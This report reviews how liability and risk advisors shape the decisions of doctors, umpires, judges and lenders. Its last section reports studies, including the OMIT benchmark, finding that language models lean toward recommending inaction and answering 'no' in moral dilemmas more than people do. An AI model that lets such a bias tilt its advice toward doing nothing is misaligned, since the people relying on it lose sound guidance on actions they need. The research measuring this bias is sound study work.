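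So in this system, liability mostly led to assurance. The extra tests look excessive, since they cost money and had no visible benefit for patients. But active-duty personnel are healthier than most patients, so missed diagnoses may be too rare among them to show up in the death rate. Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to be salaried. Frakes and Gruber call their own evidence "suggestive".

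The same two economists found avoidance in childbirth care in the same health system. MIT News reports that doctors with immunity performed about 4% more caesarean sections than doctors whom patients could sue. Gruber's explanation is that doctors treat less when they fear being blamed for something they did. The finding contradicts a common belief that obstetricians perform caesareans to protect themselves. In research described by the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, obstetricians with higher caesarean rates were sued less often, and so were higher-spending doctors in general. These are only correlations, and those doctors may have had fewer bad outcomes.

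### Studies that disagree

Most other research on defensive medicine examines what happened when American states made lawsuits less rewarding, typically by capping damages for pain and suffering. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings of this kind. They conclude that caps usually reduced the amount of care without making patients worse off, which implies that some of the care had been defensive.

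But they exclude diagnostic tests from that conclusion, and the military study found its largest effect in testing. One study found that caps and some other reforms reduced orders for X-rays. Another found that caps increased spending on imaging among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. Studies of individual states found no effect. An analysis published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that Medicare spending rose when malpractice claims became less frequent. The increase was clearest in the part of Medicare that pays for doctors' services and outpatient care.

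One possible explanation for the conflicting findings is that doctors who are less afraid of being sued order fewer tests but take on more high-risk patients and procedures, so total spending could rise or fall. Another is that doctors most dislike the stress, lost time and harm to their reputation that come with being sued, which immunity removes but caps on damages don't. Most doctors carry insurance that pays the damages, but it doesn't cover these other harms.

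Evidence from China supports the second explanation. Fang, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, linked malpractice suits in one city to health insurance claims. After a lawsuit, doctors turned away high-risk patients and operated less, but ordered more diagnostic tests and more traditional Chinese medicine. Patients' outcomes did not improve. Doctors reacted in much the same way whether their hospital won or lost, and far more strongly when someone assaulted a colleague, so money was probably not their main concern.

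The reaction spread to departments that had not been sued, was strongest in those that did similar work, and disappeared within ten weeks. Fang and colleagues conclude that a lawsuit affects doctors while it is fresh in their minds. A risk advisor might prolong the fear by mentioning possible harm several times a day, or doctors might get used to the warnings, as they seem to get used to lawsuits.

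### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Few courts have yet decided cases about medical AI, so researchers ask members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical ones. Most malpractice claims settle, but these mock jurors' answers still matter because lawyers on both sides consider what a jury would decide when they negotiate a settlement.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consults an AI system on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.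 A higher rating means the doctor is less likely to be liable.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the US and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts have no lay juries and rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts.

| The AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
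|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged the doctor more favorably for accepting advice to give standard care. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, five times the usual amount, the 2020 American group slightly preferred the doctor who accepted it, and the later groups showed no significant preference. So no group favored a doctor for being cautious and keeping to the standard dose against the AI's advice.

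Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the American pattern held up, but it also weakened, with the penalty for rejecting standard advice falling from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two studies recruited through different companies and worded the question a little differently, so the drop does not necessarily mean that Americans have become more relaxed about doctors who disagree with AI. Tobia and colleagues discarded about a third of the answers because participants failed comprehension checks, although including them did not change the results.

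In every version the patient got chemotherapy, so neither study shows whether jurors prefer giving treatment to withholding it. But the results suggest how jurors might view a recorded AI warning about warfarin. If guidelines call for the drug and the AI advises against it, the AI's advice is nonstandard, and jurors would probably judge a doctor who rejects it about as leniently as one who follows it. If the guidelines also advise against the drug, the doctor has a strong legal reason to follow the AI's advice.

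### Missed findings on a scan

A 2025 study in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein and colleagues is closer to the use of a risk advisor, because the software warns of something the doctor has missed. The study also included a version without any AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public judged two radiologists, one who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain and another who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest.

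In the brain case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and almost three quarters when the AI had found it. By these figures, a radiologist who misses a bleed is slightly less likely to be held liable if the AI missed it too, and much more likely if the AI found it.

Participants were less likely to side against the radiologist when they were told how often the AI makes mistakes. In one version, both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, and participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Only a third sided with the patient. Bernstein suggests that without this information, people assume AI "gets everything perfect".

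*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study, tested whether jurors judge radiologists differently if they read the scan before seeing the AI's result. The 282 participants read about the same brain bleed, which the AI had again found and the radiologist had missed. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI, 52.9% did, although the radiologist's conclusion and the patient's brain damage were the same. Participants seem to have rewarded visible effort, which assurance practices such as ordering extra tests also provide.

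The safest course for the radiologist in these cases is to report a bleed whenever the AI does. In the follow-up study's story, that would have led to less treatment. The patient had stroke symptoms, and because the radiologist saw no bleeding, doctors gave t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots and is dangerous if the brain is bleeding. A radiologist who deferred to a false alarm would have kept t-PA from a patient who might have needed it. In the chest case, deferring to a false alarm would instead mean more scans and perhaps a biopsy.

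No version of these radiology cases had jurors judge a doctor who had followed a false alarm. Grayson Baird, a co-author quoted in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, thinks radiologists already have too many incentives to agree with the software. If a radiologist disagrees and turns out to be wrong, Baird says, "this will be used against you". The resulting agreement causes patients anxiety and needless follow-up.

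### What the law asks of doctors

Courts judge a doctor by what a reasonable doctor would have understood and done in the circumstances. The law does not require doctors to follow software's advice, even when the software is more accurate than the average doctor. A doctor may have had good grounds to distrust an opaque system or to think that the patient was an exception.

That standard changes as medicine does. Medical Economics (2025) reports that American courts can now look beyond what most doctors do and consider evidence-based guidelines. If an AI tool becomes widespread and clearly useful, courts may expect a reasonable doctor to consider it. David Simon, a law professor interviewed by the magazine, thinks it "very likely" that AI will reshape the standard of care, gradually and in some specialties before others. Tobia and colleagues similarly predict that the legal incentive to accept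 AI advice will grow as more doctors use it, because participants in their study thought a decision more reasonable if they believed most doctors would make it.

Doctors and developers may end up sharing the blame when an AI system causes harm. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected to be legally responsible for such harm, and another 41% wanted to share responsibility with the manufacturer. Shefali Patil, a management professor quoted by Medical Economics, argues that assistive AI is "shifting liability onto physicians", who have to interpret technology that its makers cannot fully explain.

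Doctors can also protect themselves by not consulting an AI system. Tinglong Dai, a business professor at Johns Hopkins, built a mathematical model of doctors who choose whether to consult one and who may later face a lawsuit. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) reports that the model predicted doctors would consult the system less often when they were unsure what to do. They would then go without its advice in the cases where it could be most useful. Doctors can't avoid advice this way with software like AI Consult, which runs whether or not the clinician asks.

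### Tennis umpires under review

Tennis provides the clearest field evidence on how people behave when a machine can expose their mistakes. In 2006 professional tournaments began to let players challenge an umpire's call. When a player did so, a camera system called Hawk-Eye worked out where the ball had landed, a big screen showed the result to the crowd, and that result replaced the umpire's call. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025) compares 109 men's matches from before the change, when Hawk-Eye was already recording for television, with 589 from after it.

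Umpires made somewhat fewer mistakes under review. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell from about 14% by 1.1 percentage points, or 8%. This estimate adjusts for differences between points and matches, and it is not statistically significant.

A larger change occurred within 20 mm of the line, where the share of balls that umpires called in rose from 42.8% to 49%. (Almog and colleagues report a 12.6% increase, though 6.2 points is 14.5% of the earlier rate.) The rate of wrong calls rose by about 8.5 points for balls that landed just out and fell for balls that landed just in.

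The two mistakes have different consequences. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in and a player challenges, the challenger correctly wins the point. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball out, play stops and the players can't resume the rally. The umpire must either order a new point or give this one to the challenger, often in front of an angry player. Almog and colleagues estimate that under review, umpires cared 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out. An umpire who had previously called a ball out whenever that seemed more likely than not would now do so only if the probability was at least 58%.

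This is a threshold shift, because the umpires wanted more certainty before stopping play, while their ability to tell close balls apart did not measurably change. Letting play continue is the default, so here the fear of public correction led to inaction. The error rate on close serves rose by 22.9%, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024). The final calls were still more accurate than before, because Hawk-Eye corrected many of the mistakes.

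The comparison is limited because the earlier matches came from only seven tournaments, with 556 balls within 20 mm of the line, and there was no control group of tournaments without review. Hawk-Eye also overrules people, while a risk advisor leaves them to decide. But the shift took more than a year to develop fully, which suggests that a short trial of a risk advisor could miss a similar change among doctors.

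Almog suggests that a bail judge might release fewer people if an algorithm could overrule the judge for releasing someone dangerous. An algorithm that recommends release could have the opposite effect, by reducing the judge's exposure to blame.

### Which mistakes come to light

Jurors hear only about warnings that doctors ignored and that turned out to be right. If eleven of twelve warnings are false, a doctor who overrides them all will be right eleven times, and none of those eleven patients will have a reason to sue. The twelfth patient may sue, and in court that warning will look like good advice. A doctor who obeys all twelve may put eleven patients through a needless test or delay, but few of them will be hurt badly enough to call a lawyer. Obeying is therefore often safer for the doctor even when it is worse for patients overall.

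A patient who has a stroke after a doctor withholds warfarin might well sue, but the doctor's defense is stronger if the only warning on record is about bleeding. Jurors in Tobia's study were fairly lenient with doctors who had followed advice that proved wrong. Software that checks only prescriptions therefore gives doctors an excuse for withholding the drug but none for prescribing it, which is the imbalance people worry about with risk advisors. Software that also flags an untreated risk of stroke makes withholding harder to defend.

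Fear of blame clearly changes what doctors do, but nobody has yet measured how much a recorded AI warning would add to that effect. Full immunity from liability cut military hospital spending by only 5%, and a recorded warning changes a doctor's legal position much less than immunity does. A warning probably matters most when the decision is already close, and for tests, which are easy to add and hard to criticize afterwards.

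## Risk scores and recommendations in courts and lending

A warning can change a doctor's estimate of a risk or how much risk the doctor will accept, and counting dropped orders doesn't show which happened. Green and Chen (2021) separated the two in an experiment on bail and home loans, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. The experiment is the most direct test so far of whether risk advisors make people more cautious.

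### Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it

Green and Chen divide a decision about risk into two stages. A judge first estimates the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The judge then decides whether that chance is acceptable, considering how jail would affect someone who has not been convicted. Officials who favor risk scores usually assume that a score improves the estimate and leaves the second stage to the judge.

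Earlier experiments could not show whether risk scores changed people's estimates of risk, how they weighed that risk, or both, because the researchers recorded only the sentences. In one that Green and Chen describe, 83 law students passed sentences in imaginary cases. Seeing a risk score led them to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. In another, 340 judges who saw a score became more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one.

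Green and Chen had some participants estimate risks and others make decisions. Estimating a risk first would have made people think about risk as they decided, and the experimenters suspected that seeing a risk score had the same effect. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analyzed the answers of the 2,140 who passed their checks. Each participant handled either bail cases or applications for government home-improvement loans. Some saw a risk score with every case and others did not. Within each of those groups, about a quarter estimated risks and the rest made decisions.

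The cases came from real records of 300 defendants and 300 borrowers. The score was a probability in steps of 10%, with no recommendation. Green and Chen worked out how risky each case looked to the people deciding it by averaging the risk estimates of people who had assessed it under the same condition. If the score affects only people's estimates, they should make the same decisions at a given level of perceived risk whether or not they see the score.

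### What the scores changed

In the loan cases, the score lowered participants' average estimate of an applicant's chance of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. Yet participants rejected about as many applicants (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it). They were stricter with the score at every level of perceived risk. For example, an applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and 18.8% with it.

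In the bail cases, the score hardly changed people's estimates of risk, but it made their decisions depend more on those estimates. For a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, the score lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points. At a perceived risk of 60%, it raised the chance by 8.7 points.

These are different kinds of change, as a calculation from Green and Chen's statistical model makes clear. The model gives the log-odds that a participant will refuse the loan or detain the defendant, with perceived risk measured in tens of percentage points. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the risk at which a typical participant is equally likely to decide either way:

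```
loans, no score:    −4.15 + 0.60 × risk = 0    risk = 69%
loans, with score:  −3.41 + 0.65 × risk = 0    risk = 52%
bail, no score:     −2.74 + 0.60 × risk = 0    risk = 46%
bail, with score:   −3.88 + 0.87 × risk = 0    risk = 45%
```

The score lowered the break-even point for loans by 17 points, a large threshold shift, though the exact figures are extrapolations because few applicants looked that risky. The break-even point for bail barely moved. Participants became more lenient with defendants well below it and harsher with those above it, so the bail result is not evidence of greater caution overall.

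Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

Green and Chen then simulated what would have happened if the score had improved people's estimates without affecting how they weighed risk.

| Simulated outcome | Score changes estimates only | Score changes estimates and weighing |
|---|---|---|
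| Loan applications rejected | 14.9% | 23.2% |
| Loan decisions that fit what the borrower later did | 75.6% | 70.7% |
| Bail decisions that fit what the defendant later did | 57.7% | 60.4% |
| Gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants | 5.6 points | 7.5 points |

Without any score, the simulated rejection rate was 22.2%. Better estimates alone would therefore have increased lending by 7.3 percentage points, but the change in how people weighed risk more than cancelled that gain. This produced the paper's headline result, a cut in government aid reported as 8.3% but actually 8.3 percentage points.

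The change in weighing reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, so it also widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 points. Participants rated Black defendants as riskier on average, so fewer of them benefited from the extra leniency toward low-risk defendants.

### Doubts about the loan result

The participants were laypeople, not judges or loan officers. Green and Chen cite research in which judges and financial professionals showed many of the same biases as laypeople, but experience could still matter a great deal. A loan officer knows roughly how many borrowers default, but most laypeople don't, which may be why participants who didn't see the score put the average risk as high as 38.5%.

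People deciding on loans may never estimate an applicant's chance of default. They might instead rank the applicants and reject the worst fifth or so. People who did this would reject about 22% of applicants with or without a score. But because a different group supplied the estimates, and those estimates fell by 14 points, the analysis would record a sharp drop in risk tolerance. The nearly constant rejection rate fits this explanation about as well as it fits increased caution. Green and Chen report that their data rule out some alternatives, such as the score making people more confident in their estimates. Telling every participant how often borrowers default would help test the ranking explanation.

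Even if the shift was real, it may not have been excessive. Whether it was depends on how bad a default is compared with refusing someone who would have repaid, and the experiment set no values for either. The people making decisions also had nothing at stake, since only those estimating risks earned a bonus for accuracy.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Unlike a risk score, a recommendation includes a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a change in Kentucky's bail law to measure the effect of adding recommendations. Judges there already had access to risk scores before the state began recommending how to act on them.

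Kentucky officials scored each arrested person from 0 to 24 on a checklist of factors such as past convictions and missed court dates. They described the case to a judge by phone, and could mention whether the person's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge then decided within minutes whether to require money bail. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It left the scoring unchanged and recommended nothing for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

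About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing fewer than a third of those defendants without money bail. After the law, that share rose about 15 percentage points, or roughly 50%, relative to the trend among high-risk cases.

This figure is an upper limit on the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Some judges may have been reacting to a rating they had never asked for. Albright dealt with this by looking at defendants on either side of the two cut-offs:

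| Cut-off | What changes at the cut-off | Jump in lenient bail before the law | Jump after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 points | the label and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Between 5 and 6 points | the label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

The jump at the upper cut-off grew by 6.2 points, which combines the effect of the recommendation with any increase in the use of labels. The lower cut-off shows how much the use of labels increased. If every judge considered the label after the law, the ratio of 7.9 to 9.9 implies that judges had considered it in about 80% of cases before. The label's own effect at the upper cut-off could then be at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points. Judges newly considered the label in only the remaining 20% of cases, so its wider use accounts for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, leaving between 4.6 and 6.2 points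 for the recommendation. Albright describes this as an increase of 30 to 40%, relative to the 16% of defendants just above the cut-off who got lenient bail.

The correction is uncertain because it assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both cut-offs, and the data from before the law cover less than three months. The difference between the two jumps at the lower cut-off was also not statistically significant. But a separate check supports the main finding. Judges would have learned almost nothing new from a "low risk" label for people arrested for minor offenses who had no risk factors, yet lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group, from a base of 66%.

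### Why a recommendation might matter

If a recommendation only conveyed risk, it should have had little effect on judges who already knew the risk level. Albright proposes that the recommendation reduced the blame judges expected, because they could point to the law if a released defendant committed a crime. In *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a Minneapolis Fed account of the study, Albright says "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

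Albright supports this with anecdotes. Judges in New York often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a deadly crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the low bail had gone against the man's risk assessment. So a recommendation to detain could make release riskier for the official, just as a recorded warning can make an override riskier for a doctor.

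However, Albright did not measure blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature had the right to set bail policy, or because giving a reason for an override took slightly more effort than agreeing. All three explanations predict more leniency after the law. They would predict different results if some judges received the same recommendation without anyone else knowing, because it would then offer no protection from criticism.

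Changing bail decisions also may not change how many people are in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on Kentucky and Virginia found that reforms using risk tools had little or no effect on incarceration rates, although the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants. Judges varied widely in how closely they followed the advice. In Kentucky, some defendants who were spared money bail could perhaps have paid it anyway.

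### Trials of the Public Safety Assessment

Randomized trials with working judges are better evidence than laboratory experiments or studies of changes in the law. The main trials used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool used in dozens of American jurisdictions. It gives an arrested person two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of committing a new crime, and a separate flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction adds rules that turn these results into a recommendation.

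*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the last digit of the case number determined whether the court saw the PSA. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, in which decisions moved modestly toward the recommendations when the court saw the PSA. Among people rated 5 for risk of new crime, for example, 45% got a signature bond (release on a promise to return, without payment) when the court saw the PSA, compared with 58% when it didn't.

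Across the whole trial, the PSA made no significant difference to crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. About 28% of people were accused of a new crime when the court had the PSA, and 27% when it did not. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the ratings predicted behavior poorly in Dane County and that bail rarely deterred anyone. They estimate that the bail decision affects whether a person misbehaves for about 5% of those arrested. If so, the extra bail for people rated 5 was cautious but improved safety very little, though it apparently did not add much time in jail either.

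Early data from the trial, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyze in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show why the overall effect was so small. When the PSA recommended cash bail, showing the recommendation to judges raised the share of people who got cash bail from 43% to 52%. When it recommended a signature bond, showing it to judges lowered that share from 15% to 11%, which almost cancelled out the increase.

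A trial of the same tool in four Utah counties had a different result. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 first arrests. Judges there decided from written files without a hearing, and most of them were far stricter than the PSA. The proportions below come from the counts in the two papers:

| | Dane County, early data | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release without money bail | about 64% | about 65% |
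| Court granted it without seeing the PSA | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Court granted it after seeing the PSA | 74.4% | 23.6% |

The increase in Utah is far too large to be chance, given about 5,000 people in each group. It came almost entirely from people whom the PSA recommended releasing. Judges released 20% of them when they didn't see the recommendation and 28% when they did. When the PSA recommended bail or detention, judges released about 15% whether or not they saw the recommendation.

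So a risk advisor can make judges more lenient if they started out stricter than its recommendations. The PSA recommended release about equally often in both places, but the Utah judges had much more room to become lenient. They still required cash bail for most of the people the tool recommended releasing.

### Texas, felony sentences and immigration detention

The effect of a risk tool can also be short-lived. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) compared people booked into jail in Travis County, Texas, just before and just after the county's overnight introduction of risk assessment. Release without a financial condition rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. In an earlier version of the paper, Sloan and colleagues attributed the changes mainly to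 poor defendants, who are least able to pay bail.

Judges may have gradually returned to their old habits once the new forms became routine. A trial of only a few weeks could therefore overestimate a score's lasting effect, or miss a slow change like the one among tennis umpires.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges in felony cases gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to defendants with lower scores. Scores therefore affected decisions in both directions, as they did in Green and Chen's bail cases. Like the older experiments, the sentencing study doesn't show whether the judges changed their estimates of risk or their tolerance for it.

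The largest change occurred in immigration detention. According to research by David Hausman that Albright summarizes, release rates fell by half after US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) stopped giving its officers recommendations to release people. This drop would be expected if the recommendations had protected officers from blame. But ICE's risk predictions changed at the same time, so officers may have been responding to higher estimated risks. Hausman's data cannot separate these two explanations, so the Kentucky study is more informative even though its effect was smaller.

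### When the cautious choice is to act

Refusing a loan is an omission and detaining a defendant is an act, yet both are the cautious choice. If risk advisors worked only by strengthening omission bias, they should produce more refused loans and fewer detentions.

Green and Chen's results partly fit that pattern, since their participants became stricter with loans and detained fewer people on average. But omission bias doesn't explain why the score made them more willing to detain people who looked dangerous. What counts as doing nothing is also debatable in a bail case. Imai and colleagues treat release as the baseline, but an arrested person is already in custody and would stay there if the judge did nothing.

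Blame offers a simpler account of what the cautious choices have in common. McKay points out that a lender's or judge's mistakes are visible only after a lenient decision:

| Decision | Cautious choice | Mistake that people see | Mistake that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan application | refuse, an omission | a borrower defaults | a rejected applicant would have repaid |
| Release before trial | detain or require bail, an act | a released defendant commits a crime | a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble |

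Before the 2011 law, Kentucky judges required money bail for most people at low or moderate risk. If the judges were reluctant to act, something else outweighed that reluctance, plausibly the fear of making a visible mistake.

A bail score also gives judges less information than it seems to about whether intervening will help. Imai and colleagues note that a risk score predicts only what will happen if the judge does not intervene. They divide defendants into four groups: those who would stay out of trouble either way, those who would be rearrested either way, those whom bail would stop from offending, and those who would offend only because of bail. A judge can't tell from a high score whether bail would stop a defendant from offending or whether the defendant would be rearrested regardless.

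Suppose a defendant has a 60% chance of rearrest if released without bail and a 55% chance with cash bail. The judge sees a score of 60%, but requiring bail reduces the risk by only 5 percentage points. A judge who treats the whole 60% as preventable will require bail too readily, even if the score is accurate and the judge's tolerance for risk hasn't changed. A lender doesn't face this problem, because refusing a loan removes the whole risk of default. But the lender's score doesn't measure how much the applicant needs the loan, for example to replace a roof.

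## Whether language models themselves favour inaction

Unlike a bail score, which is only a number, a language model's advice is written in sentences that can favour one choice. The worry about risk advisors is based on the premise that their advice emphasises the harms of acting. Researchers have tested part of that premise by giving language models difficult choices and recording how often they recommend doing nothing.

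### The paired-default method

A model that advises against an operation may have judged it too dangerous, or it may lean against intervening at all. To tell these apart, researchers describe the same choice twice, reversing what happens if the decision maker does nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who has hit a deer. The deer lies badly injured on a forest road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver asks, and the model has to say whether the driver should ask. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model has to say whether the driver should stop the friend.

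| Friend is waiting: tell them to go ahead? | Friend is about to act: stop them? | What the two answers have in common |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the deer dies quickly |
| no | yes | the deer stays alive and suffers |
| no | no | the driver does nothing (omission bias) |
| yes | yes | the driver intervenes (action bias) |

A model that answers "no" to both versions leaves the deer to suffer in one and lets it die in the other. Unless those outcomes are equally good, one of the answers is wrong.

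Some mistakes of this kind come from inconsistency rather than a preference for inaction. A model that answered by tossing a coin would say "no" twice in a quarter of the pairs and "yes" twice in another quarter. A model that preferred inaction would give more double "no" answers than double "yes" answers, so both figures are needed to detect the preference.

The two versions also aren't always equivalent. Lee and colleagues worry that a model might advise going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled, but advise against scheduling the same operation. But the operation was probably scheduled for a medical reason, and a sensible advisor could treat the booking as evidence. The benchmark avoids one form of this problem by never making the driver's counterpart a boss or commander, whose orders a model might defer to, but a friend or a hospital committee can still know something that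 the decision maker doesn't.

### Comparing models with people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with human participants in four studies. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

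In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than the participants did. They also favoured inaction in the other problems, though less obviously. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models' apparently greater altruism depended on whether the altruistic option required action. When it required none, the models chose it 99.25% of the time on average, compared with about half the time when they had to act. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

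Cheung and colleagues found the lean towards inaction again in a preregistered study with 474 people and in another with 491, which used everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In these studies, most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever "no" meant, a bias that people barely showed. On the forum problems, rewording a question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

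### The pull toward "no"

A bias toward answering "no" doesn't always make a model's advice more cautious. The model might answer "no" both to "should this patient have warfarin?" and to "should this patient go without warfarin?" If a hospital's software asks the model whether anything is wrong with an order, the bias makes warnings rarer.

A bias towards answering "no" also makes omission bias harder to measure, because in the deer example doing nothing is the "no" answer. Cheung and colleagues reworded their questions to separate the two biases. Lee and colleagues did not, so some of what they count as omission bias may be a bias towards "no".

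The lean toward "no" also appears outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks, and found that they favoured "no" even when it meant agreeing. When the options in English questions were labelled "yes" and "no" instead of A and B, models chose the answer equivalent to "no" 31% to 203% more often, depending on the model.

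Newer models have this problem in more varied forms. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models about 1.35 million times, independently varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels. Huang scores each bias from −1 to +1. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total bias toward "no" of −0.91, close to the maximum. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a tendency to pick the option printed last accounted for −0.21. The model had almost no bias toward rejecting the proposal itself. Switching reasoning on reduced the total bias by 0.70.

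GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, looked nearly unbiased on ordinary yes-or-no questions (−0.08). But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (+0.42). Every model Huang tested had some bias of this general kind, and newer or larger models were not reliably less biased.

Huang sorted the dilemmas by whether an option served the greater good or followed a moral rule, not by whether it required action, so the study doesn't measure omission bias. But it suggests that written advice is more trustworthy than a forced "yes" or "no". When the models stated their decision in their own words, 97.5% of 23,035 responses clearly chose one option. Two other models read these responses to record the choice and agreed in 99.3% of cases. The choices also correlated strongly with ratings the models had given on numerical scales, typically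 at 0.87. A risk advisor that writes comments, like AI Consult, is closer to the free-response format than to a yes-or-no test.

### The OMIT benchmark

Cheung and colleagues' first study used only 13 moral dilemmas. Lee and colleagues built a larger set, called OMIT, by having GPT-5 rewrite 680 ambiguous scenarios from an existing collection, each as a pair with opposite defaults. GPT-4.1 mini then answered every pair five times, each time as a follower of a different school of ethics, such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total effect on well-being, or Kant's ethics of duty. Lee and colleagues kept the 218 pairs for which at least one school consistently favored one outcome and at least one other consistently favored the opposite.

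Lee and colleagues tested eight models on these pairs, then five more as a supplement. The table gives the share of pairs in each category, so rows may not add up to exactly 100%.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
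| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| *Supplement:* GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

The number after some names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model less often did nothing both times. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the larger models may also have been trained differently.

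Ten of the 13 models leaned toward inaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned toward action, as did Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o, though only slightly. In the main group of eight, Gemini had the least omission bias and the most action bias. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3.5 27B were both more consistent than Gemini, but a ranking by omission bias alone would have made Gemini look like the most dependable model.

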